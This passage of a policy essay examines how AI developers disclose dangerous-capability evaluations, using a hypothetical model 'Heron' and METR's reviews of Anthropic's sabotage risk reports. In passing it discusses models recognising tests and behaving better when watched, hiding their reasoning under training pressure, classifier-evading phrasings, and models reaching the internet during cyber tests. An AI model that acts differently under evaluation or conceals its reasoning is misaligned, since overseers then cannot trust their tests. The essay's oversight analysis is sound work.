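| Study limitations | Small groups and harmless stand-in organisms | Public | No |
| Fully specified threat models | The pathogen, and the steps at which a novice gets stuck | Trusted networks | Yes |
| In-depth methods | The full design of the novice trial | Trusted networks | No |
| Detailed analysis and interpretation | What the results imply for a real attack | Trusted networks | Yes |
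| Model enhancements | The fine-tuning and tools that raised the score to 71% | Trusted networks | Yes |
| Specific model vulnerabilities | The phrasing that beats the classifier | Private | Yes |
| Training data | The data that made Heron better at a biological test | Private | No |
| Private datasets | The 200 questions | Private | No |

Much of this is sensible. The first tier includes the study's limitations, which companies may be tempted to leave out, and an example question with the dangerous parts removed. In an invented example, McCaslin and colleagues black out the pathogen's name and the whole method, but readers can still see that the task requires a detailed protocol with four separate parts, that a good answer includes about 600 words of steps, and that the question is of average difficulty for the test.

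The third tier's treatment of vulnerabilities is also mostly right. The Frontier Model Forum would let a company share a vulnerability more widely after fixing it, or after a set period such as 12 months. That works for the phrasing that gets past Heron's classifier, because the company can retrain the classifier and every customer gets the new version at once. It wouldn't work for a model whose weights anyone can download, because the company can't fix the copies. A 12-month limit also wouldn't work for pathogen instructions, which will be just as effective after it expires.

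The reasons for keeping training data private are less clear. The Forum cites misuse and attention hazards, but also "proprietary concerns". A company may have a good commercial reason to withhold its data, but that isn't evidence that publishing the data would help someone misuse it.

The bigger problem is that the Forum recommends sharing information more widely only when there is "high confidence" that this won't create a hazard.

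That standard counts the harm from publishing but leaves out the benefit. In the invented example, publishing saved 50 lives and caused an expected 40 deaths. Nobody could have had high confidence that it was harmless, so the company would have kept the detail private, and ten more people would have died on average.

### Elicitation, interpretation and claims of inability

The Forum says its experts disagreed about whether companies should publicly disclose elicitation techniques, which it calls model enhancements. Many favored disclosure, but not enough agreed for the Forum to put these techniques in the first tier. As a compromise, it suggests that a company could publish the number of hours it spent on elicitation, or a general principle such as giving the model tools, and share the rest with trusted networks.

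McCaslin and colleagues ask for much more. Under STREAM, companies would publish all their elicitation details except the truly sensitive ones, for which they would provide an attestation. They have the better argument for most details. Readers need to know whether a model got five attempts at a question or could search a public database, as Heron's jump from 12% to 71% showed, and attackers can learn both techniques without a system card. But the company should not publish a recipe for fine-tuning away Heron's refusals.

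The Forum is also too cautious about interpretation. It puts detailed analysis of what proxy tests imply about real harm in its second tier, although it allows companies to publish some of this at a high level. If Heron's maker publishes Heron's scores but shares its reasoning only with trusted experts, the public can't follow the argument for release. The company can explain that novices usually fail at troubleshooting, that Heron helps with it, and that the classifier blocks most of that help, without naming a pathogen or the hardest step in growing it.

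Some experts told the Forum that companies should be more open when they claim that a model lacks an ability. If the model can't help with a weapon, a description of the test reveals little that an attacker could use. If the claim is wrong, outsiders need the description to find the mistake. This is a good argument for publishing methods and scores, but not for publishing the test questions, which could contain dangerous information whether or not the model answers them correctly.

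### What readers can infer from silence

When a model crosses a capability threshold, by contrast, the Forum suggests that researchers may keep most of the potentially harmful information private and publish only something general, such as the overall risk level. For 10 of the 18 items, how much a company publishes can depend on the results. But if companies share details of reassuring results and withhold details of alarming ones, readers can infer from the missing details that a result was alarming.

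Economists call the extreme version of this "unravelling". Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom worked it out in 1981, in papers about sellers who know more than buyers, and Milgrom reviewed the idea in *What the Seller Won't Tell You* (2008). Suppose five companies run the same novice trial and find uplifts of 0, 10, 20, 30 and 40 points respectively. Readers know that all five have results.

1. If nobody publishes, readers assume that each model has the average uplift of 20 points. The companies with 0 and 10 publish, because they look better than that.
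2. The remaining three average 30 points, so the company with 20 now publishes too.
3. The last two average 35, so the company with 30 publishes.
4. Only one company is still silent, and readers know that its result must be 40.

The argument holds fully only if readers know that the company has a result, publishing it has no downside, and readers can verify it. AI companies often meet none of these conditions. A silent company may not have run the test, publishing may create a real information hazard, and outsiders usually can't check the scores.

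Readers may not reason this way, either. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested the idea with a simple game in which one player had private information and could choose whether to share it. These players shared good news and withheld bad news, and many of the players receiving the information weren't suspicious enough of silence unless they got repeated feedback. The game had nothing to do with weapons, but it suggests that casual readers may take a gap in Heron's report as a sign that nothing is wrong, while an attacker who studies every report closely may learn from the gap where to look.

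Leaving out a result is most dangerous for narrow categories. Suppose Heron's maker tests four areas of biology, publishes low scores for three and leaves out the fourth. Attackers can then infer which area to ask Heron about, even though the company has published no dangerous fact. The same thing happens if one system card includes a virology score and the next one doesn't. Leaving out the overall rating is less of a problem, because the Forum wants companies to publish it anyway.

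A company can avoid most of this by deciding which kinds of results to publish before it sees any. Heron's maker could decide to always publish an overall rating, the size and design of its trials and one combined biology score, and never publish scores for particular pathogens, even when they are all zero. It would then have to follow the same rule for every model. Readers would learn nothing from a missing pathogen score, because no report would contain one. Deciding in advance also makes it harder for a company to hide an embarrassing result by calling it hazardous.

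Under a fixed rule, the company would have to withhold some harmless information that would have reassured people, and publish some alarming results that it would prefer to keep quiet. The rule also can't anticipate everything. If Heron unexpectedly suggests a new kind of weapon, the company shouldn't publish the idea just because the rule has no category for it. It could prepare for this by giving the same outside reviewer a confidential annex with every report, even when there is nothing sensitive to include, so that the existence of an annex doesn't signal a sensitive finding. The company would still need to tell the public if the finding changed its overall rating.

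### Two papers about dangerous biology and chemistry

Scientists faced a similar choice in 2011. Two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, had altered H5N1 bird flu so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers often use as stand-ins for people. That December, an American biosecurity advisory board recommended that the journals *Science* and *Nature* publish the conclusions without the details that would let others repeat the work.

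Supporters of full publication argued that health officials needed those details to recognise similar changes in wild and farmed birds. Opponents worried that somebody would copy the virus or release it by accident. There was also no workable way to get redacted details to the scientists and officials who needed them. In March 2012 the board reviewed revised versions of both papers and supported publishing them, voting unanimously for Kawaoka's and 12 to 6 for Fouchier's. Both were in print by the end of June.

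The other case is a short 2022 paper by Fabio Urbina and three colleagues. It describes how a small American company that used AI to look for new medicines tried using its software to look for toxic molecules instead. In under six hours, the software proposed 40,000 candidates, including some known chemical weapons. Urbina and colleagues published this result as a warning to their field, but they withheld the list of molecules and didn't make any of them.

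Their choice was easier because the warning didn't depend on the dangerous details. A drug company could learn that it should control access to its software without seeing the molecules. With H5N1, officials wanted to monitor birds using the same details that might have helped an attacker. The 2022 paper still created an idea hazard, since some readers may never have thought of using drug software this way. But people skilled enough to do it could probably have had the idea themselves, while many drug researchers had apparently given misuse little thought.

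Most AI risk reports are more like the 2022 paper than the H5N1 dispute. Heron's maker can warn people that Heron helps novices without publishing the help it gives. The H5N1 dispute is more relevant when defenders need the dangerous detail itself, as when a DNA supplier has to know which orders to block. The dispute also shows that a trusted network has to exist before anyone needs it. Fouchier had already described his work at a conference in September 2011, three months before the board asked for redactions. A company that waits for an alarming result before deciding whom to tell may have the same problem.

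### Has a published risk report helped anyone do harm?

There seems to be no publicly known case of a published risk assessment contributing to misuse. The Forum warns that reports may "unwittingly increase the very risks they seek to better understand", but gives no example, and McCaslin and colleagues also describe the danger as a possibility. The scientists in the five biological cases that Anthropic disclosed in September were using its models for their own research, so they probably didn't need a system card to give them the idea.

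The lack of known attacks using published details is weak evidence that publishing them is safe. Companies have usually removed the most dangerous details first, so their record is little guide to what would happen if they stopped. Attackers also don't list their sources, so a published detail could have helped one without anyone knowing. And for catastrophic risks, we should expect a clean record even if publishing is a bad idea. In the invented example, the detail had a one in 25,000 chance of ever leading to a successful attack. If companies published a thousand details like it, the expected number of deaths would be 40,000, but there would be about a 96% chance of no successful attack.

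The lack of a known case is stronger evidence for more common harms. Cyberattacks and fraud happen every day, so if system cards were giving criminals a lot of help, investigators would probably have noticed by now. Companies could also look for smaller effects. Heron's maker could search its logs for requests that copy the wording of its published example, and compare how often people asked about a subject before and after a report mentioned it. This study would miss anyone who took the idea to another company's model, and some of any increase would come from journalists and curious readers. But it would be inexpensive, and companies that cite information hazards as a reason for secrecy should be willing to run it.

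## How can outsiders check what the public cannot see?

Heron's maker has good reason to withhold its 200 laboratory questions, but without them readers can't tell how good the test was. They usually can't repeat it either. Even on public benchmarks, Reuel and colleagues found that 96.5% of reported results lacked at least one of the basic settings needed to reproduce them. The practical alternative is for the company to show the withheld material to a few outsiders, who then publish their assessment of it.

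### Attestation, step by step

Suppose the company has blacked out four passages in Heron's biological chapter. An attestation would work like this:

1. The company marks each passage it wants to remove and writes down why.
2. It gives an independent reviewer the full chapter, the redacted version and the evidence behind them.
3. The reviewer asks questions and checks some of the answers against test logs or interviews with staff.
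4. The company publishes the redacted chapter and shows where each gap is.
5. The reviewer publishes a statement of what it read, whether the redactions were justified, and whether the company's conclusion stands.

A company can easily make the last step worthless with a vague statement. If Heron's card mentions only that "external experts reviewed this chapter", readers don't know whether the experts saw the four passages or agreed with anything. A useful statement would be that the reviewer read all four passages and all 200 questions, found that three passages would help an attacker and the fourth would only embarrass the company, and concluded that the risk rating is still reasonable.

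The reviewer should also state whether the withheld text affects the argument for the company's risk rating. A company can be right to hide a weakness in its classifier even when that weakness is the best reason to doubt its "low" rating. If the reviewer comments only on whether the secrecy is justified, readers won't learn that the hidden text weakens the case for the rating.

### METR's review of the 2025 pilot

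In 2025 Anthropic tried this procedure on a report about sabotage, meaning harmful actions a model takes on its own that contribute to a later catastrophe. The report focused on Claude Opus 4 and didn't cover people using the model to make weapons, but a company could have a biological chapter reviewed the same way. Anthropic (2025) removed text that would make misuse easier, and commercially sensitive text that it thought would benefit the public too little. METR and an internal team that stress-tests Anthropic's safety work saw the whole report, and Anthropic asked both to comment on the redactions.

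According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic gave METR the missing text, along with the internal team's draft review, sample data from earlier tests of the model's behaviour, and the evidence it had used to decide that Opus 4 was below one of Anthropic's capability thresholds. METR then sent Anthropic a list of ten assumptions and asked it to confirm or deny each one. These included that nobody had trained the model in a way that would silently reduce an ability the thresholds cover, and that the model had no known abilities that METR lacked the tools to bring out.

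This checklist led to probably the most important discovery of the review. One assumption was that training had not put pressure on the model's written reasoning. This matters because a model that gets lower marks for admitting bad intentions may learn to stop writing them down. Anthropic first answered that the pressure was negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report. A reader of the public version could not have caught this mistake.

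METR assessed how much Anthropic had redacted, whether its reasons were convincing, whether it had fairly weighed them against the public's interest in knowing, and whether the missing text affected any of METR's disagreements. The redactions were fairly small. They covered how Anthropic filters data and trains its models, how the models differ between generations, and the state of its internal research. METR thought they were justified, but found that two hidden details mattered to its assessment: an estimate of how much Anthropic had scaled up its computing for Opus 4, and how Opus 4.1 differed from Opus 4. METR recommended summarising them, and in the final report Anthropic at least disclosed that it had shared these details with METR.

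METR agreed that the risk of sabotage was very low, but it didn't accept the whole argument. Anthropic had argued that Opus 4 couldn't reliably hide its reasoning on complex tasks. METR replied that recognising a test might be a simple task, which the model could learn to do without writing out its reasoning. If so, Opus 4's good behaviour in tests would be weaker evidence than Anthropic claimed. An earlier draft of METR's review listed 6 significant issues and 17 minor ones, and the final version listed 3 and 9. Much of that drop came from Anthropic fixing the problems, although METR also found new ones.

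METR openly described the limits of its review. It wanted to interview employees who hadn't seen Anthropic's answers to the checklist, a good way to catch a false answer, but it spoke to only one. It couldn't verify the computing estimates. Anthropic had the right to read the review before publication to protect confidential information, though it made no changes. METR received the draft on 20 August and published its review on 28 October, 69 days later. That is acceptable for models that are already public, but much too slow for deciding whether to release one.

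### Agreeing with the answer but not the argument

In March, METR (2026) reviewed a similar report on Claude Opus 4.6. METR's main disagreement was again that the model might have behaved better because it recognised the tests.

METR was much more critical of a section in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report on whether Opus 4.6, or a weaker model, could automate research and development. Anthropic had rated the risk of a resulting catastrophe as very low, partly because of a survey about how people used the model. METR concluded that the report didn't adequately support this rating. It criticised the survey's sample size, framing and coarse answer options, and cited its own earlier research on how hard it is to get accurate answers to such questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no" and overlooked the possibility that a model could greatly speed up AI research before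 it could do all of the work.

METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low. METR had tested the model since its release, and nobody had publicly reported that it had automated any key field. With only the evidence in Anthropic's report, METR would probably have disagreed with the rating.

A headline that "METR agrees with Anthropic" would therefore be true but quite misleading. Readers need to know whether the reviewer thinks the conclusion is right and, separately, whether the company's evidence supports it. The second question matters more for future models. If Heron's maker bases its rating on a weak survey and the rating turns out to be right, it may use the same survey for Heron's successor, before there is any later evidence to make up for the survey's weakness.

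METR published one review of the original section and another that accounted for the changes it expected Anthropic to make, and it recommends the original review. Keeping both is good practice. Otherwise, if a company corrected its report after a critical review, later readers wouldn't know what the reviewer had objected to. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR also used private material from its previous review, including a report with five passages missing from the public version and answers to more than two dozen questions. But Anthropic didn't ask it to comment on particular redactions this time, so METR mostly checked Anthropic's reasoning.

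### Has anyone done this for biology or cyber?

These METR reviews cover what a model might do on its own and the automation of research. The closest equivalent for biology seems to be SecureBio's report on one of Anthropic's recent risk reports. SecureBio's report describes an assessment in which an outside party sees all the private data behind a risk rating, gets answers to follow-up questions and publishes its own conclusion. Anthropic doesn't appear to have arranged such an assessment for the chemical and biological part of the Claude Mythos 5.1 system card, although it gave outsiders an early version of the model to test for other risks.

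A comparable review of a cyber section is even harder to find, and Anthropic's risk reports don't have a cyber chapter to review. Outsiders have run many cyber tests, but a test doesn't check the company's argument. AISI could measure how often Heron takes over a simulated network without learning that the company had ignored a worse result of its own. Investigations of incidents are useful but narrower. METR has investigated the Hugging Face attack, and according to a letter from Casar's office, Anthropic has committed to working with METR on an independent review of the break-ins during its own cyber tests.

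Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, has the power to request an external review of its risk reports but had not requested one when the August 2026 report came out. Mowshowitz thought it should do so next time at the very least. In its policy, Anthropic says only that it will "work towards a practice of" seeking public external reviews, as Mowshowitz noted in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, so it wasn't breaking a promise. But in June Anthropic (2026) had called on governments to require developers to engage external evaluators, a duty it hadn't fully taken on itself.

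The August report included a review of its misalignment section by Claude Mythos 5, which Constantin reports took 24 minutes. The review called one part "more reassuring than the full record supports" and revealed that senior staff had disagreed over whether to raise the risk rating. These disclosures are valuable, and Claude could search far more material than a small team of people. But Claude is Anthropic's product and was reviewing a report about Claude models, a conflict of interest that the review itself noted. It would be better for an outside body to choose the questions, have an AI model search the records, and then check the most important answers by hand.

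### Who should do the checking?

Every kind of checker has some reason to go easy on a company.

| | Government institutes | Non-profit evaluators | Commercial auditors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examples | AISI, and CAISI in the US | METR, SecureBio | Irregular |
| Access | Mostly by agreement with the developer | By agreement, and different for each project | Whatever the contract allows |
| Funding | Taxpayers | Grants and donations, sometimes fees from developers | Fees, usually from the company under review |
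| Freedom to publish | Up to the government, which may keep security findings secret | Often good, but developers can ask to remove confidential details | Depends on the contract |
| Main conflict of interest | The government may want AI companies to invest in the country or supply its own agencies | Needs the developer's goodwill to get access again | Wants the client's next contract |

Government institutes are probably best placed to check the most dangerous material. Anthropic says AISI and CAISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, helped it find weaknesses in its safeguards, including jailbreaks tailored to its defences. Governments also have intelligence about who is trying to make weapons. For example, a government could have checked Anthropic's belief that hostile states weren't making theft of Mythos 5 a priority, though the public might never learn what it found.

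Institutes can also help by keeping some test questions away from developers, so that models can't learn the answers in training. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a guide on the website of Canada's industry ministry (ISED), recommends holding back part of each test and suggests that impartial third parties, including government institutes, are well suited to holding it. A model that does much better on the released questions than on the hidden ones has probably learned some of the answers. The guide also calls on evaluators to disclose their relationship with the developer.

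Non-profit evaluators have gone further in writing rules for themselves. AEF-1 is a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, whose members include SecureBio. SecureBio, which helped to write it, sorts its own practices under the standard into five areas:

- **Access.** SecureBio tests a version close to the one the company will release, and also asks for one without safety filters or safety training. If it thinks its access was inadequate, it says so in public.
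- **Conflicts of interest.** It sometimes charges for-profit firms for the cost of a test and sometimes takes no money. It discloses which, and never accepts funding that depends on the results.
- **Autonomy.** It chooses its own methods and controls the analysis and wording of its public reports.
- **Transparency.** It publishes the results, the settings and tools it used, and how long it had the model.
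- **Sensitive information.** It withholds dangerous details and protected intellectual property. Developers can point out confidential business information before publication, but they can't remove a bad result. SecureBio also states whether any redaction materially affects its conclusions.

These are good rules, and the last one addresses the main weakness of a vague attestation. But SecureBio is describing its own conduct, and an outsider can't easily check whether it follows the rules. The funding rule also removes only part of the conflict of interest, because an evaluator whose payment doesn't depend on the result may still worry about losing access to the next model if its report is harsh. The standard can't force a developer to provide the unfiltered version either, so SecureBio can only tell readers that it didn't get one.

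METR has had to accept weaker terms. Its earlier agreements with companies required it to submit some evaluation reports for approval. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot that improved on those agreements but still let a company withdraw without any announcement until it approved the use of its private information. Companies could also redact or anonymise that information, and METR mentioned a redaction only when it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. If the company with the worst results withdrew from such a pilot, the final report would make the industry look safer than it is. An evaluator could prevent this by publishing the list of participants on the first day.

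Commercial auditors could grow much faster than charities or government institutes because they can charge for their work, but being paid also gives them the most obvious conflict of interest. The security firm Irregular illustrates another conflict. Casar's office asked Anthropic whether anyone at Anthropic or Irregular had noticed strange network traffic in the test environments from which Claude models reached the internet. Irregular may have done nothing wrong, but a firm shouldn't judge what went wrong in a test it was involved in.

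### Four levels of assurance

*Frontier AI Auditing*, by Brundage and colleagues, proposes making audits of AI companies more like financial audits. An auditor would examine the whole company, including its security, its internal use of models and how it makes decisions, and would state which of four levels of confidence readers should have in the result. The first level matches the best current practice, and Brundage and colleagues recommend it as a minimum for all developers of advanced models. They want the leading companies to reach the second level soon. At that level, auditors see more private information, rely less on the company's word and look at more of the company. The top two levels aren't feasible yet. At the fourth, an auditor could rule out serious deception by the company.

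METR's 2025 review fell far short of full verification because METR had to take many of Anthropic's answers on trust. A company determined to lie might well have gone undetected. Labelling each review with the level of assurance it provides would at least stop people from treating a careful reading of a company's documents as proof that the documents are true.

To keep auditors independent, Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose their financial ties and staff to wait before moving between an auditor and a developer. Standard contracts would make it harder for companies to shop around for a lenient auditor. They also propose a body like the one that oversees accounting firms in the United States, which would audit the auditors and could withdraw their accreditation. Some of the paper's contributors work at METR, Apollo Research and UL Solutions, which could get more work if companies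 adopted these ideas. The paper's criticism of the current system still seems right, and most of the proposals would restrict auditors as much as developers.

The proposals are least developed on who should pay the auditors. Brundage and colleagues call for urgent work on alternatives to payment by the company under audit but don't settle on one in their main recommendations. All large developers could pay into a fund, with a separate body choosing each developer's auditor.

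Audits also go out of date. If Heron's maker changes the classifier a week after an audit, the audit's conclusion may not apply to the new version. Brundage and colleagues want each finding to list the conditions under which it holds and to expire when those conditions change. An attestation in a system card should do the same, because customers may read the card months later.

### Evaluators inside the company

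Even an honest and thorough attestation can omit what the company has overlooked. Anthropic's February 2026 report, for example, didn't cover the contractors' platforms, where the biological classifiers were off. A reviewer could have read the full unredacted report without learning of the gap. To find it, someone would have had to examine the systems themselves and check which traffic the classifiers missed.

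This is the best argument for embedding outside evaluators in a company, so that they can investigate as the work goes on. In his September 2026 essay "We Must Pace the Frontier", Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to doing this, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. Embedded evaluators could also avoid the delay of a review like METR's, since they would already know the company when it had to decide on a release.

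The value of the pledges depends on their terms. An evaluator who has a desk at Heron's maker but needs permission to open each file may learn less than METR did from its checklist. Readers should look for the evaluators' names and employers, who chose them, which systems they can inspect without asking, and whether they can publish a disagreement or warn a government without the company's approval. The company should also have to announce when an evaluator leaves early, because otherwise it could end an awkward investigation as quietly as a company could leave METR's pilot.

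Outside evaluators who work in a company's offices may become reluctant to embarrass the safety team they see every day, and some may hope for a job there. Requiring them to wait before taking such a job would help, as would replacing them regularly. The company should also continue to commission reviews from people who have never worked in its offices.

### Sealing a test before running it

One technical aid can spare reviewers from having to trust a company about dates. Suppose Heron's maker wants to prove that it didn't replace difficult questions with easier ones after seeing Heron's results. It can't publish the 200 questions beforehand, but it can publish a cryptographic hash of them, which works like a fingerprint for a file. A common method, SHA-256, turns a file of any length into a string of 64 characters. The company calculates:

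h = SHA-256(r followed by the questions)

Here r is a long random string that the company keeps secret until after the test. Before the test, the company publishes h somewhere it can't change the date, such as a newspaper or a public log run by others. After the test, it gives r and the questions to a reviewer, who repeats the calculation. If the result matches h, the questions are the same ones the company had when it published h. Changing a single comma would produce a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same hash.

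The random string matters most when the secret is short. If the company hashed only the sentence "The threshold is 20 points", anyone could try every number from 0 to 100 and find the one that matched. Revealing a threshold like this usually isn't dangerous, so the company should publish it. Hashes are more useful for test questions, model answers and thresholds that would reveal a particular pathogen.

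The company can also hash each question separately, with a different random string for each, so that a reviewer with little time can check a sample. If the company had replaced 20 of the 200 questions, a reviewer who checked 20 at random would find at least one replacement about 89% of the time.

A match proves that nobody has altered the file since the company published the hash, but the test could still have been poor. The questions could have been too easy from the start, or the company could have tested Heron with its refusals on and no access to the literature. The reviewer has to judge the questions and check in the test logs that the company used them.

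A company could also cheat by publishing a separate hash for each of ten thresholds and later revealing only the convenient one. To prevent this, companies should label each hash with the test it belongs to and eventually show the reviewer the contents of every one. Correcting an honest mistake in the answer key also changes the hash. When this happens, the company can publish a new hash with the date and reason for the change, and let the reviewer compare the two versions.
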